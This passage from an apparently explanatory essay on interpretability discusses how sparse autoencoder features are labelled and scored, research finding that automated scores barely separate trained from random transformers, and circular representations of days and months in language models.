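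For many purposes, though, people don't need to know how often concepts in general are linear. An engineer who wants to detect one kind of deception needs good evidence about that concept in that model. The sampling problem affects people who take past successes as a reason to expect the next concept to be linear, or to use linear tools without checking.

### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

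Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this circularity, because they find directions without being given any concepts. A researcher can also treat the thousands of features that an autoencoder has learned as a population, draw 100 at random, and report how many have a clear meaning.

Naming the features brings concepts back in. There are too many features to name by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write a label for each feature based on the texts that activate it most. In fuzzing, a common way to score a label, a language model is given passages with some words marked and uses only the label to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. A wrong label can easily pass if the test passages resemble the texts used to write it. For example, if a feature responds only to the word "papers" but is labeled "written documents", the label will do well on passages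 that contain "papers" and on unrelated passages, such as ones about football. It would fail on passages that contain "essays" or "contracts", but a random sample of text may include few of them.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores reveal anything about what a network has learned. Their paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using several versions of each model:

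- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- two versions with random weights that matched the trained weights in mean and variance, one of which kept the trained word embeddings;
- a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so that words had no stable identity.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 randomly chosen features. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Standard measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations were also often similar.

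Heap and colleagues plot these scores but don't tabulate them, and a sample of 100 features can be too small to reveal a modest gap. If the AUROC of individual features had a standard deviation of 0.15, two averages of 100 features could differ by about 0.04 by chance. Still, an average score that barely changes when the weights are random cannot be good evidence of learned concepts.

Examining the features shows why the scores are so similar. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, vehicle papers and student papers. Its label, which described uses of the word "papers", was basically correct. As with the untrained BERT and the film reviews, the label fits a feature that training did not produce.

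Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks that averaging the scores hides. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many words and still matched their labels. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few words, and those that responded to more tended to have worse labels.

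Heap and colleagues also cite more favourable results. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, automated scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and in another study, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in their own smallest models. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts often coincide with rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something beyond what a random network contains.

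Sampling an autoencoder's features at random doesn't show what share of a network's concepts are directions either, because an autoencoder can only produce directions. If 90 of 100 sampled features have good labels, we can estimate that about 90% of the autoencoder's features do, but the sample leaves out any concepts the network represents in some other way.

### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, since a network could store them separately.

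An autoencoder that has to rebuild points on a circle using only a few features at a time tends to learn many similar directions around the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the results. In GPT-2 small, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

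Engels and colleagues had picked out the circles by eye, on the axes that showed them best, so they also measured all the groups in GPT-2 with two numerical tests. For days of the week, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information however the plane was rotated, whereas independent coordinates would share none. Days, months and years all scored among the most clearly multi-dimensional groups. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use them for arithmetic with days and months.

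A researcher who started from single concepts could easily miss that they are arranged in a circle. If the seven days of the week are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, then along the direction that points to Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. A threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday perfectly, and the same method works for every other day. The researcher would find a working direction for each day but no evidence of the circle.

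The relation "next day" would give the opposite result. The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90. The seven steps lead back to the start, so they sum to zero. If Park and colleagues' leave-one-out test used these seven pairs, the average of the other six steps would point in exactly the opposite direction to the one left out, and the test would indicate that the concept has no linear representation. Yet the order of the days is regular in this example, since each day is the previous one rotated by 51 degrees.

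Engels and colleagues still consider such features linear in a broader sense, because a circle lies in a plane within activation space. The days of the week support the hypothesis under that definition but count against it if each concept must have a single direction.
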